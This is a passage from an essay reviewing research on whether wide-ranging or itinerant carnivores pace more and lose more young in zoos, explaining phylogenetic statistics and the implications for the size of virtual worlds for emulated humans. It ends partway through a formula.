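# Natural Ranging Behaviour, Brain Size and Welfare in Captivity, and What They Imply for Emulated Humans

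## How can the welfare of different species in captivity be compared?

Zoos keep several thousand species of wild animal, and some adjust to captivity far better than others. Under broadly similar care, one species breeds readily while a close relative paces, breeds poorly or loses most of its young. For example, pacing is rare in captive brown bears but common in captive polar bears, according to Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016) in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*. The same paper later lists grizzly bears, which are North American brown bears, among the species at risk, so the contrast is not perfectly clean. Biologists have looked for the explanation in the animals' natural lives. Confinement may be hardest on species that roam widely in the wild, or on those with large brains.

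The answer also bears on emulated humans, which nobody has yet built. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure closely enough to behave as that brain would, and an emulated human is such a model of a human brain. It would live in a virtual world, the simulated surroundings that it perceives and acts in, and somebody would have to decide how large to make that world. A zoo bear may pace all day even though it has food, shelter and a vet. If the bear paces because it lacks space, and people would be affected in a similar way, a small virtual world could be a bad home for an emulated human, however well its other needs were met. The size of the world may matter much less if the pacing has little to do with space.

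A species' annual home range is the area that one animal typically uses over a year in the wild. Enrichment is a change to a captive environment meant to improve welfare by adding stimulation, choice or outlets for natural behaviour, such as platforms to climb or food that takes work to get. Welfare means how an animal feels. Animals can't tell researchers how they feel, so researchers rely on things they can count, chiefly repetitive behaviour and the deaths of young.

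### What pacing can show

Stereotypic behaviour is repetitive, apparently functionless behaviour, such as pacing or swaying, that is common in some captive animals. Route-tracing is stereotypic behaviour in which an animal repeatedly follows the same path, usually by pacing. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* sets the minimum for macaques at three repetitions of walking back and forth or in a circle, or five seconds of doing so.

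Route-tracing is by far the most common form of stereotypic behaviour in carnivores. Kroshko and colleagues collected published observations of 450 stereotypic animals and found that 78% traced routes. Across the 23 species with data on at least five stereotypic animals, the median share of time these animals spent on stereotypic behaviour ranged between species from under 1% to about 55%.

Those figures measure severity, meaning the time that affected animals spend on the behaviour, and exclude animals that never do it. Kroshko and colleagues had little choice but to use severity, because researchers tend to select animals that already pace, and their studies therefore cannot show what proportion of a species paces. As a result, a species in which one animal in twenty paces all day scores worse than a species in which every animal paces for an hour. In primates, at least, severity correlates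 with the average time across all animals.

*Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours* (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025), a review not yet peer-reviewed, draws on hundreds of studies to assess whether stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing, and related habits, such as fur-plucking, indicate that an animal is unhappy. Barren cages, early loss of the mother and long food shortages tend to cause these behaviours. Animals given a choice usually avoid the housing that causes them, and antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs often reduce them. Mason and Kitchenham conclude that housing that causes repetitive behaviour also causes prolonged bad moods. They do not think a single bout means the animal is distressed at that moment, because many bouts occur just before a meal and frightened animals often stop. Their search for studies was not systematic (it grew out of a collection that Mason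 began in 1988), and they offer their conclusions as hypotheses to be tested.

The absence of pacing is much harder to interpret, because some stressed animals become inactive instead. In one study that Mason and Kitchenham review, nearby construction noise made zoo carnivores show more signs of stress and hide more, but pace much less. In another, repetitive behaviour made up about the same share of all observations of coyotes in small and large enclosures. But the coyotes were less active in the small enclosures, where repetitive behaviour took up 17–19% of their active time, against 8–10% in the large ones. Sometimes repetitive behaviour appears only once conditions are bad enough. In farmed mink, small cages and a lack of swimming water each had a negligible effect, but together they produced repetitive behaviour. Among animals in the same poor conditions, the most repetitive individuals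 may even be better off, and 54 of 90 studies of such differences reported signs of this.

Mason and Kitchenham conclude that researchers should not use repetitive behaviour to compare the welfare of different species, because brains differ in how readily they fall into repetition. In bad conditions, rhesus monkeys tend to develop repetitive habits, while closely related cynomolgus monkeys slump and sit still, which does not mean they are content. This rule complicates comparisons between bear species. It comes from within the field, as Mason is also an author of the main carnivore comparisons.

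I̶t̶ ̶d̶o̶e̶s̶

 not forbid every use of the measure across species, though. It forbids the inference that polar bears are worse off than brown bears because they pace more. A study of many species can still ask whether pacing increases with home range, since quirks of temperament that have nothing to do with home range will blur the pattern without creating it. The danger lies in quirks that go along with home range. If wide-ranging species are simply more active, they may pace more without feeling worse, and a careful study has to test for that.

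Pacing may also reflect past harm. In *Ethological scars*, Mason, Coleman and colleagues (2026) examined this in 240 rhesus macaques at two American primate research centres. According to the study's data file, *Abnormal repetitive behaviour and exposure to negative experiences in rhesus monkeys* (2026), the researchers listed twelve kinds of bad event or condition. Two were current conditions, living in a single cage and having a cage low down near the door. The other ten were in the past, and included early loss of the mother, changes of cage, aggression from a cagemate, time in hospital and use in research projects. Scorers who did not know how a monkey behaved gave it between 0 and 1 for each item, for a lifetime total of at most 12. Cameras then sampled its behaviour about every five minutes, for three to four hours a day over four or five days.

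At one centre, all kinds of repetitive behaviour increased with total lifetime hardship, and past and present hardship both contributed. At the other, past hardship strongly predicted the behaviour, while present conditions had no apparent effect. Pacing and rocking were more closely linked to past hardship than hair-plucking was, according to a secondary account, Faunalytics' *Lifetime Hardship Predicts Repetitive Behavior In Macaques*. The study is observational, so the behaviour could cause some of the hardship, because a monkey that already behaves oddly may see the vet and change cages more often.

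Greening and McBride, in *Stereotypies and other abnormal behavior in welfare assessment*, go further and hold that long-standing stereotypic behaviour probably no longer results from the animal's present surroundings. Mason and Kitchenham are less willing to dismiss it as an effect of past conditions. Persistent pacing might mean that better housing has not improved the animal's mood, or it might reflect the quality of its whole life. Differences in animals' histories could also affect comparisons between species. If zoos take more of their polar bears from the wild than they do other species, or hand-rear more of them, polar bears could differ in pacing for that reason alone. Kroshko and colleagues asked zoos and authors which animals were wild-caught, but learned the answer for only about 15% and dropped that part of the analysis.

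### What infant deaths can show

Infant mortality is the share of captive-born young that die within 30 days, and juvenile mortality is the share that die within one year. Recording a death requires less judgement than recording pacing. Poor welfare can also impair a mother's care of her young, so their deaths can reflect her stress whether she paces or hides. In the carnivore records that Kroshko and colleagues assembled, more than 8,900 of about 25,000 infants died before 30 days. Median infant mortality for each species ranged from zero in the North American river otter to over 90% in Pallas's cat, a small wild cat of Central Asia.

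Infant mortality in zoos can be high because of a species' life history, the pace at which it grows, breeds and dies, rather than because of captivity. Some species bear helpless young that die in large numbers anywhere. For this reason, Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and Mason (2018), in *Phylogenetic comparative methods*, call it naive to use raw infant mortality as a measure of welfare. Comparing zoo populations with wild ones can address this problem. When Clubb and Mason found in their original 2003 carnivore study that wide-ranging species lost more infants in zoos, they collected death rates from wild populations to check that these species do not lose more young everywhere.

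Zoo records also complicate comparisons between species. Keepers may notice the birth and death of a bear cub more reliably than those of a smaller animal's young. Some zoos cull surplus young, so a Swiss-led study of ruminant lifespans excluded all animals that died within two years of birth. The *International Zoo Yearbook*, the source of most of the carnivore figures, stopped publishing data on infant deaths in 2000.

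### Why each species is not a separate piece of evidence

Even with perfect measures of welfare, comparing species poses a statistical problem. Ordinary tests assume that data points are independent, but related species are often alike because they inherited traits from common ancestors. Mellor and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of eight bird species that tests whether birds need to fly. Several species of swallow, which fly a great deal, do worse in captivity than several species of flamingo, which fly little. But the flamingos also share large bodies, watery habitats and filter feeding, and any of these might explain why they do better. The eight species therefore provide little more evidence than two independent data points would.

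An example with numbers shows how much this can matter. The four species below are invented.

| Species | Annual home range (km²) | Time spent pacing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox A | 1 | 6 |
| Fox B | 3 | 4 |
| Bear A | 9 | 16 |
| Bear B | 11 | 14 |

Treated as four independent points, they give a correlation of 0.90. On the best-fitting line, pacing rises by 1.1 percentage points for each extra square kilometre. The explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in pacing that the line accounts for, is 0.82. This looks like strong evidence that roaming species pace more.

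Within each pair of nearest relatives, the species with the larger range (Fox B or Bear B) paces less. The whole upward trend comes from the difference between foxes and bears, which also differ in size, diet and much else.

In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method that accounts for how closely species are related. It replaces the values for individual species with differences between relatives, called contrasts. Two fox species and two bear species yield three contrasts: fox against fox, bear against bear, and the average fox against the average bear. Lineages that split earlier have had more time to diverge, so the method divides each contrast by the square root of the evolutionary time separating its two sides. Suppose that the two foxes split 2 million years ago, as did the two bears, and that foxes and bears split 33 million years ago.

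- Within each pair the branches add up to 2 + 2 = 4, with a square root of 2. The difference in range (2) becomes 1 and the difference in pacing (−2) becomes −1.
- Between foxes and bears the branches add up to 64: 31 on each side, plus 1 on each side because the ancestral averages are only estimates. The square root is 8. The difference in range (8) becomes 1 and the difference in pacing (10) becomes 1.25.

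A line through the origin then has a slope of (−1 − 1 + 1.25) ÷ 3 = −0.25, and R² falls to about 0.05, so the strong positive relationship disappears.

Contrasts are one of several phylogenetic comparative methods, which are statistical comparisons across species that allow for shared ancestry. Most recent studies use phylogenetic regression, which fits a line to the species' own values but takes the family tree into account. Researchers usually also estimate lambda, which measures how closely the data follow the tree. When lambda is 1, the results match those from contrasts. When it is 0, close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and the method behaves almost exactly like ordinary regression. The tree is itself a hypothesis, so careful researchers repeat the analysis with many plausible trees.

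A regression can also control for other variables. Large carnivores tend to have large ranges, so studies of range include body mass as a second predictor. They also need to control for husbandry, because Kroshko and colleagues found that zoos often gave wide-ranging species enclosures with little cover, which might make an animal pace whatever its natural range. Even with these controls, the result is a correlation, and only an experiment can show that a change in housing helps.

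Statistical significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce such a strong pattern, so it is worth also looking at R² in these studies. Mellor and colleagues warn that significant effects across species are often small. They also cite a minimum of about 20 species for acceptable statistical power. A study with fewer species may miss a real effect.

In a small sample, a single species can also determine the result. To check for this, researchers can remove each species in turn and rerun the regression on the rest. A species is influential if removing it markedly changes the estimated relationship. In the invented example, all four species are influential, because removing any one changes the slope from −0.25 to about +0.11. The data therefore cannot establish even the direction of the effect. Kroshko and colleagues instead tested for outliers, which can miss influential species.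 A species with an extreme home range may pull the regression line so close to itself that it no longer looks like an outlier. Among the carnivores, the polar bear is the obvious species to check because its range is enormous.

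## Do wide-ranging carnivores fare worse in captivity?

The idea that roaming animals suffer most in zoos is well known largely because of a two-page paper in *Nature*, *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003). Clubb and Mason reported that carnivores that range widely in the wild perform more stereotypic behaviour in captivity and lose more of their infants. They concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep such species or phase them out. The claim about infant deaths has not held up, but the one about stereotypic behaviour has, at least for pacing.

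### The original study

At the time, the usual explanation for pacing in carnivores was frustrated hunting. Keepers feed zoo tigers, so the tigers don't have to find, stalk and kill prey as they would in the wild. The explanation was plausible because pacing tends to peak shortly before meals, and enrichment that makes animals work for food often reduces it. *Pacing polar bears and stoical sheep* (Clubb and Mason, 2004) lists several other explanations. The species that pace most might be territorial, wide-ranging, naturally more active than others, or used to a varied diet that no zoo provides.

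The best remedy depends on why carnivores pace. If they pace because they cannot hunt, zoos can hide their food or give them whole carcasses, but these measures may do little for animals that pace because they cannot roam. An experiment is unlikely to show which explanation is right, because researchers cannot breed carnivores that differ only in how far their ancestors travelled.

Clubb and Mason instead used existing differences between species. For each species, they took the median level of stereotypic behaviour and the median infant mortality in captivity, and tested whether the species' typical behaviour in the wild predicted either one. They ran the tests with and without a correction for shared ancestry. They also collected data on husbandry to check whether differences in housing explained the results.

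The pair took all their data from other people's records. The Independent reported in 2003 that they had drawn on more than 1,000 scientific papers. According to Kroshko and colleagues, who later extended the database, it covered about 800 captive animals, about 270 of which performed stereotypic behaviour. The figures on wild behaviour came from a search of 18 journals from 1960 to 1999. The figures on infant deaths covered about 18,000 births and came from fur farms and the *International Zoo Yearbook*.

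Accounts of the study differ on the number of species. Clubb and Mason give 35, as did the press, but Kroshko and colleagues give 33 without explaining the difference. Their table also marks 33 species as part of the original database.

Of the features of life in the wild that Clubb and Mason tested, only home range size and daily travel distance predicted stereotypic behaviour. In a fuller analysis, *Natural behavioural biology as a risk factor in carnivore welfare*, Mason and Clubb (2007) looked at hunting in several ways, including the number of hunts per day and the proportion of flesh in the diet, and found no link to stereotypic behaviour. Infant mortality was higher in species that have large home ranges, travel far each day or are territorial.

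According to Kroshko and colleagues, the 2003 study identified the combination of a large home range and a large body as the risk factor for stereotypic behaviour. It therefore did not show that range mattered independently of body size.

News reports focused on space. Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure is about one millionth the size of the bear's minimum home range. No zoo can close that gap. In Deseret News' *Zoo life especially hard on animals that roam widely* (2003), Mason said that most zoos needed larger and more complex exhibits for roving animals. Otherwise, she suggested, they could replace wide-ranging animals with smaller-ranging species as the old ones died. By 2007 the advice also included providing several dens, changing the surroundings from day to day, and giving the animals more control over what they are exposed to.

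### Does home range still predict pacing?

In 2016, Kroshko and colleagues, including Clubb and Mason, repeated the study with a larger database. They added about 60 studies, most of them from 2000 to 2010, and included seals and their relatives, which the original had left out. Because students often observe the same zoo animals year after year, the team identified repeat observations and counted each animal only once. They also dropped every species with fewer than five stereotypic animals, a rule the original study did not have. Even after the update, five of the original study's species had only one stereotypic animal each. One of these was the kinkajou, a tree-dwelling relative of the raccoon, which had the highest score in the database at 57%.

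These rules left 23 species and 417 stereotypic animals. For seven of the species, the table gives infant mortality and behaviour figures, the latter for stereotypic animals only.

| Species | Time spent on stereotypic behaviour (%) | Stereotypic animals | Infant mortality (%) | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey seal | 54.6 | 11 | 33.3 | 125 |
| Cheetah | 24.6 | 8 | 25.0 | 844 |
| Polar bear | 21.9 | 79 | 64.7 | 263 |
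| Brown bear | 19.9 | 8 | 0.0 | 1,005 |
| Lion | 9.5 | 10 | 42.2 | 2,552 |
| Snow leopard | 6.2 | 20 | 14.3 | 546 |
| Red fox | 0.2 | 11 | 22.2 | 599 |

Among bears that show stereotypic behaviour, polar bears and brown bears spend almost the same share of their time on it, even though they are the standard contrast between a species that struggles in captivity and one that copes. The gap is wider for route-tracing alone, at 30% against 20%. Most of the contrast must therefore come from how many bears pace, which the database cannot measure. Lions also fit the pattern less well than press reports implied in 2003, when both Scientific American and Deseret News used them as an example of a wide-ranging species that paces. Sixteen of the 23 species scored higher than lions.

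Across all the species, though, home range did predict route-tracing: affected animals from wide-ranging species spent more of their time on it. This time the relationship held after the researchers allowed for body mass. Mass alone predicted nothing, although range and mass together predicted route-tracing better than range alone. The link with range was weaker for all forms of stereotypic behaviour combined, and became significant only when the analysis allowed for enclosure cover.

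Daily travel distance also predicted route-tracing at first. But species with large ranges tend to travel further each day, so either feature could have produced both results. Kroshko and colleagues put both into the same regression, which compares species that travel similar distances but differ in range, and vice versa. Range size still predicted route-tracing, but daily travel distance no longer did. If anything, species that travelled further each day paced slightly less than others with similar ranges.

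This counts against the simplest account of pacing, that the animal is making up the distance it would have covered in the wild. It also makes it less likely that wide-ranging species pace more simply because they are more active. Kroshko and colleagues tested activity directly and found that species active for more of the day in the wild did not trace routes more, but the test covered only about 15 species and could have missed a modest effect.

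The 2016 study also found some new support for the hunting explanation. Species that chase their prey over long distances, such as cheetahs, spent more time route-tracing, and this effect seemed to be separate from that of home range. However, the main test had data for only five species. *Abnormal repetitive route-tracing in captive Carnivora* (Mellor, Mendl and colleagues, 2017) set out to examine hunting style more thoroughly, using a database of 2,337 animals from 57 species and measures such as top speed and gait during the chase. *Does natural foraging niche influence captive animal health and welfare?* (Mellor, 2020), a summary of the doctoral thesis that drew on this work, names risk factors for parrots and lemurs but none for carnivores. The effect of chase distance is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

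### Why the result for infant deaths is in doubt

Infant mortality could have provided a check on the pacing results, because a link between range and infant deaths would be hard to dismiss as a matter of temperament.

Kroshko and colleagues did not find that wide-ranging carnivores lose more infants in captivity. Their enlarged database held over 25,000 births, with enough data to include 49 species. Home range, daily travel distance and territoriality had all predicted infant mortality in the original study, but none did in the new analysis. Neither did the smallest home range recorded for each species, which had been an especially strong predictor. For typical home range, the trend was even reversed once the analysis allowed for body mass, with wide-ranging species losing slightly fewer infants.

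Body mass was the only predictor left, with larger species losing more infants. Kroshko and colleagues had not expected this and suspected it might be an artefact, because keepers can count large infants more easily.

They said they could not tell which study was wrong. The original link might have been a fluke, or the new analysis might have missed a real effect. There is some reason to suspect the second, because some of the added species had very few births (six for walruses and seven for Australian sea lions). Figures based on so few births are unreliable and can hide a real pattern.

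The earlier link between home range and infant deaths nevertheless looks more likely to have been a fluke. The *Yearbook* had stopped publishing infant deaths, so the team reused the old figures for the original species. The new analysis differed mainly in its extra species and revised estimates of home range, and a robust relationship should have survived both changes. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) used newer records, of zoo births from 2010 to 2019, and again found that home range predicted route-tracing but not infant deaths.

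Kroshko and colleagues did find that infant mortality varied between species within both the bear family and the dog family by more than chance would explain. At the median zoo, almost two thirds of polar bear cubs died within 30 days. The median for brown bears was zero, meaning that at least half the zoos reported no cub deaths in that period. Polar bears may have a serious breeding problem in captivity even if wide-ranging species do not generally lose more young.

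Without the infant deaths, pacing is almost the only evidence that wide-ranging carnivores have worse welfare. Kroshko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results harder to interpret, since a small-ranging species that seldom paces may be stressed but inactive. The recommendation to phase out wide-ranging species therefore has weaker support than it seemed to have in 2003. It would need evidence that the replacement species were better off, not just that they paced less. The case for improving the enclosures of animals that pace is much less affected, because it doesn't depend on comparing species.

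### How strong is the evidence on pacing?

The 2016 study came from the same research group as the original, and 18 of its 23 species were already in the original database, as were about 270 of the 450 stereotypic animals collected in total, so it was not an independent replication. The agreement between the two studies shows that the pacing result holds with better methods and some extra data. It is much weaker evidence that a different team, with entirely different animals, would find the same thing.

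Each test of home range also used fewer than the full 23 species, because many species lacked data on one feature or another. The published statistics show how many species each test used.

They also show the effect of one-tailed testing. A P-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the two things were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. An ordinary two-tailed test counts strong patterns in either direction, while a one-tailed test counts only those in the predicted direction, which halves the P-value and makes a significant result easier to get. Kroshko and colleagues used one-tailed tests for almost all their analyses, on the grounds that earlier work had given them clear predictions. The last column below shows roughly what two-tailed tests would have given. All the tests of home range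 allow for body mass.

| Predictor of more route-tracing | Species (approx.) | One-tailed P | Two-tailed P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger home range | 16 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Larger home range, allowing for cover | 11 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Larger home range, allowing for daily travel | 11 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| Longer daily travel | 12 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| Longer chases | 5 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Longer chases, allowing for home range | 8 | 0.048 | 0.10 |

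The main result for home range easily passes the stricter test, and still passes after allowing for cover. Daily travel distance would not have counted as a predictor under that test. The evidence that range matters independently of daily travel, and that chases matter independently of range, narrowly fails the test.

A one-tailed test also cannot establish an effect opposite to the one predicted, so a test for greater infant losses among wide-ranging species could not show that they lost fewer, even if they did.

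Another problem is the number of tests. Kroshko and colleagues examined 13 features of each species against up to three outcomes, which made 36 tests in their main analysis. Even if none of the features mattered, about two of these tests would be expected to come out significant. The home range result is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The chase distance result, which is based on five species, is much more likely to be due to chance.

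Even a real effect can be a poor predictor for any one species. Bandeli and colleagues note that home range has always explained less than 30% of the variation between species in route-tracing. A zoo that knew only a species' home range could not predict with much confidence whether its animals would pace.

Half of the behavioural studies in the 2016 database also date from 1997 or earlier, and many zoos have rebuilt their enclosures since. Few of the studies report enrichment that makes animals work for their food. It was absent or unreported in 94% of the records for tigers and 86% of those for polar bears. The pattern may therefore describe how wide-ranging carnivores reacted to the zoos of the 1990s better than how they react to good modern ones.

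Husbandry is harder to deal with, because zoos house different species differently. For example, the median polar bear enclosure measured 700 square metres and got the lowest possible score for cover, which lets an animal get out of visitors' sight. The median enclosure for Asiatic black bears measured 10,000 square metres and got the highest score, and most of those bears had feeding enrichment. Among bears that showed stereotypic behaviour, polar bears spent 22% of their time on it and Asiatic black bears 7%. Some of that difference could be due to species, but some could easily be due to housing.

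Studies within a single species show that housing can substantially affect stereotypic behaviour. In *Factors influencing the prevalence of stereotypical behaviour in captive cheetahs (Acinonyx jubatus)*, cheetahs in larger enclosures showed less of it, while those that lived alone, were fed on a predictable schedule or could see cheetahs in neighbouring enclosures showed more. Comparisons between species have to separate such effects from those of natural ranging behaviour, but the papers they draw on often barely describe the enclosures.

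Kroshko and colleagues checked whether enclosure size, cover, climbing structures, feeding routines or social groups were associated with home range. Only cover was, and the link between range and route-tracing remained after they controlled for it. But they had cover scores for only 21 species and enclosure sizes for only 17, and they said that missing details had hampered the analysis. Poor housing probably does not explain the whole pattern, though it could explain part of it.

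### An independent test in San Diego

For *Impacts of natural history and exhibit factors on carnivore welfare*, Miller, Ivy and colleagues (2019) observed 80 carnivores of 34 species in their own collections at San Diego Zoo and its Safari Park, and combined these observations with the institutions' records. They measured pacing, infant mortality, number of offspring and behavioural diversity (how varied an animal's behaviour is). Studying two institutions under the same management should remove some of the differences in husbandry that complicate comparisons in the larger database, which draws on published observations from around the world.

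Sources disagree about whether the San Diego work linked home range to welfare. *Comparative Methods and Carnivore Welfare*, a 2015 conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, reports that diet explained differences in welfare and home range did not. Species that eat many kinds of food in the wild behaved in more varied ways and bred better than dietary specialists. Bandeli and colleagues, however, cite the San Diego work as partial support for the original claim. On their reading, it found that wide-ranging species showed a trend towards more pacing and produced fewer live young per mated female.

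The two accounts of pacing are compatible, because a trend is a pattern too weak to count as statistically significant. The accounts of breeding are harder to reconcile, unless the analysis changed between 2015 and 2019. In their published summary, Miller and colleagues emphasise diet and exhibit design and do not mention home range. Animals kept further from the public paced less and had more offspring, and infant mortality was lower in large enclosures.

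The study was also too small to detect an effect of range reliably. It covered 80 animals from 34 species, an average of fewer than three per species, so one unusual animal could determine the figure for its species. Few of the species could have met the minimum of five stereotypic animals that Kroshko and colleagues required. A real but modest effect would probably produce a weak trend in a sample this small, but chance could also produce one.

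In *Enrichment and animal age, not biological variables, predict positive welfare indicators*, Ward, Hosey and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of good welfare in zoo carnivores, such as play and interest in their surroundings. Extra enrichment and the animals' age predicted these signs, but body weight, sociability and the number of habitats a species uses in the wild did not. They did not test home range, so their result does not contradict the link with pacing. The result suggests that zoos can considerably improve their carnivores' welfare whatever the species' natural history.

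## Is it the size of the range that matters, or the roaming way of life?

Species with large home ranges differ from other species in many ways. They tend to be heavier, live at lower density and travel further each day, and any of these could be the real reason they pace. Researchers have drawn different advice from the link between range and pacing. Some called for larger enclosures, some for more freedom to run, and others for more choice and control. Bandeli and colleagues therefore looked for the feature of a wide-ranging life that best predicts poor welfare. They found that it was an itinerant lifestyle, in which an animal uses one small part of a large range at a time and relocates several times a year.

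### Twelve possible explanations

The team took 12 features from the ecological literature that were likely to go with a large home range. Nine might lead a species to need a large range or allow it to have one: body mass, individual energy needs, group energy needs, meat-eating, the share of the diet that it hunts, habitat productivity, predation on adults, population density and territoriality. The other three were likely consequences of a large range: long daily travel, a large hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in navigation) and an itinerant lifestyle.

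Some of these would change the meaning of the original finding. For instance, prey species may keep to small ranges, where they know the escape routes. They might do well in zoos because they are safe from predators there, not because their natural ranges are small.

To test the 12 features, Bandeli and colleagues added newer studies to the group's database, which gave them 456 route-tracing animals from 27 species. According to the notes to their data files, *Data and code for: The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora* (2023), the behavioural records date from between 1950 and 2016. The juvenile mortality figures cover 13,518 births in 42 species at zoos from 2010 to 2019. The team also allowed for how helpless each species' young are at birth, judged by the age at which they open their eyes.

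They first checked whether each feature varied with home range, and dropped the four that did not (group energy needs, meat-eating, the share of hunted meat and hippocampus size). They then tested whether each of the other eight predicted route-tracing by itself, and put those that did into a regression with home range to see whether home range still predicted route-tracing.

### How the ratio measures roaming

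Bandeli and colleagues measured how itinerant a species is by its daily-to-annual travel ratio, which requires only its daily travel distance and annual home range. The more obvious measure is how often animals relocate, for example the number of dens they use in a year, but biologists have not recorded this for most carnivores.

If a home range of area A were a circle, its radius would be √(A/π) and its perimeter 2π√(A/π), which simplifies to 2√(πA). With a daily travel distance of D, the ratio is:

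ratio = D / (2√(πA))

The polar bear and the red fox are the paper's examples of an itinerant and a sedentary species, but the round figures in the calculation below are only illustrative.

| | Polar bear | Red fox |
|---|---|---|
| Annual home range (A) | 100,000 km² | 3 km² |
| Perimeter of a circle with that area | 1,121 km | 6.1 km |
| Daily travel distance (D) | 10 km | 7 km |
| Ratio | 0.009 | 1.14 |

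This fox walks slightly more than the length of its boundary every day. The bear would need about 112 days to do the same.

The name of the ratio is a little misleading. Bandeli and colleagues treat the perimeter of the range as a conservative estimate of the least distance an animal travels in a year. But an animal's actual annual distance is about 365 times its daily distance, so a ratio based on that would be about 1/365 for every species. The perimeter is really a measure of the range's size in kilometres, which can be compared with the distance the animal travels in a day.

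The published ratio is 1.17 for the red fox, 0.86 for the coyote, 0.36 for the American mink, 0.08 for the wolf and 0.04 for the giant panda. *Enhancing Animal Welfare in Captivity* (Cosby, 2024), a University of Guelph news item, reports that a polar bear uses less than 1% of its annual range each day. But the ratio compares two lengths, so it is not a share of the range's area.

The panda counts as itinerant despite its small home range of 7.6 km². It uses only a tiny part of this range each day and changes sites to follow the protein content of the bamboo. Mason told Cosby that she was surprised and pleased that the results helped to explain pandas, which breed notoriously badly in captivity.

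Bandeli and colleagues misstate the circumference of the panda's range as 2.83 km; a circle of 7.6 km² has a circumference of about 9.8 km. A later notice, *Correction* (Mason 2023), deals only with the reference list. If the team used 2.83 km to calculate the ratio, the correct value would be nearer 0.01 than 0.04, and the panda would look even more itinerant. The error does not affect the main results, because those tests did not include pandas.

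### What predicted pacing

The table shows the results for the eight remaining features. R² is adjusted for the number of predictors, so it can fall slightly below zero when a predictor is useless. Most of the P-values are one-tailed.

| Feature | R² alone | P alone | Still predicts route-tracing with home range included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-to-annual travel ratio | 0.63 | <0.0001 | Yes |
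| Predation on adults | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes, until the ratio is included too |
| Individual energy needs | 0.16 | 0.02 | No |
| Body mass | 0.04 | 0.09 | No |
| Population density | 0.04 | 0.10 | No |
| Habitat productivity | 0.05 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| Daily travel distance | −0.05 | 0.39 | Not tested |
| Territoriality | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Territoriality dropped out because only two of the species were not territorial. Home range by itself had an R² of 0.18.

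The ratio was clearly the best predictor of how much time affected animals spent tracing routes, with lower ratios predicting more time. The result is far too strong to be an accident of testing eight features. The R² values of 0.63 for the ratio and 0.18 for home range are not exactly comparable, though, because the first comes from 19 species and the second from 23. With so few species, a rough calculation puts the true R² for the ratio anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.85.

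The figure of 0.63 also depends on how the model treats shared ancestry. When Bandeli and colleagues added home range for the same 19 species, R² fell to 0.42. A second predictor should not normally reduce it by nearly so much. The likely reason is that lambda, which measures how closely the data follow the family tree, rose from 0 in the model with the ratio alone to 0.30 in the model with both.

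The 19 species are also an unbalanced sample of carnivores. Thirteen are cats, four are bears, and the other two are the red fox and the American mink. The red fox is the only member of the dog family, and there are no seals.

### How much depends on the polar bear and the red fox?

Home range and the ratio each still predicted route-tracing when both were in the regression. Removing each species in turn showed that the polar bear was influential for home range and the red fox for the ratio. The table gives one-tailed P-values as published, with approximate two-tailed values in brackets.

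| Species included | P for the ratio | P for home range |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.03 (0.06) |
| Without the polar bear | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.41 (0.83) |
| Without the red fox | 0.05 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.20) |

Without the polar bear, home range had no detectable effect of its own. Bandeli and colleagues conclude that range seemed to matter only because wide-ranging species tend to be itinerant. The middle row reasonably supports this conclusion, but the bottom row supports it much less well. Without the red fox, the ratio is barely significant on a one-tailed test and not significant on a two-tailed one, and its lead over home range is small. So the claim that the ratio matters and range doesn't depends a good deal on which of two extreme species one leaves out.

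Both cases call for caution. Red foxes are farmed for fur, and generations of breeding on farms may have made them calmer in cages than their wild ancestors. The polar bear figure differs between analyses. In the 2023 database, the bears that traced routes were doing so in a median of 52% of observations, compared with the 30% that Kroshko and colleagues had calculated from 26 bears a few years earlier.

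The ratio's effect is much more robust when it is the only predictor. Removing the polar bear lowers R² from 0.63 to 0.44, and removing the Eurasian lynx, the other influential species in that model, raises it to 0.69. Removing both gives 0.53. So a low ratio seems to go with more pacing, but it remains uncertain whether home range adds any predictive power.

### Do itinerant species also lose more young?

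The ratio was the only one of the eight features to predict juvenile mortality, and home range did not predict it. This may be the more important result, because it links the same trait to both pacing and juvenile deaths, and deaths are harder to attribute to temperament. The death records also come from a different source than the pacing records, and mostly from a later period, so errors in one are unlikely to recur in the other.

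The evidence is much weaker than it is for pacing. Across 22 species, the ratio had an R² of 0.13 and a one-tailed P of 0.03, or about 0.055 on a two-tailed test. Allowing for the age at which the young open their eyes strengthened the result, with the ratio explaining 28% of the remaining variation. Without the polar bear, this fell to 16%, with a two-tailed P of about 0.09. With eight independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one P-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. This concern applies less to the ratio, though, because it was already the best predictor of pacing.

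About 52% of polar bear cubs born in zoos died within a year, against an estimated 45% in the wild, where cubs also face starvation and predators. The earlier figure of 65% within 30 days isn't comparable, because it comes from older records and is a median across zoos. Grey seals had the highest losses in the dataset, with 63% of pups in zoos dying in their first year, against estimates of about 40% to 60% in the wild. Red foxes, Arctic foxes and American black bears all lost under 26% in zoos. Wild red foxes lose between 39% and 76% of their cubs, so foxes at least seem to benefit from zoos' protection.

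Grey seals provide no evidence for the itinerant lifestyle explanation, because neither test of the ratio includes them among the species plotted. They do look like a roaming animal that cannot cope with captivity, as those that trace routes spend more than half their time doing so.

### Is the ratio just home range in another form?

Home range is part of the ratio, so one might suspect that the ratio predicts pacing only because range does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio predicts pacing much better than range does. But the overlap does affect what the result means. On a logarithmic scale, which biologists commonly use for home ranges, the formula becomes:

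log(ratio) = log(D) − ½ log(A) − log(2√π)

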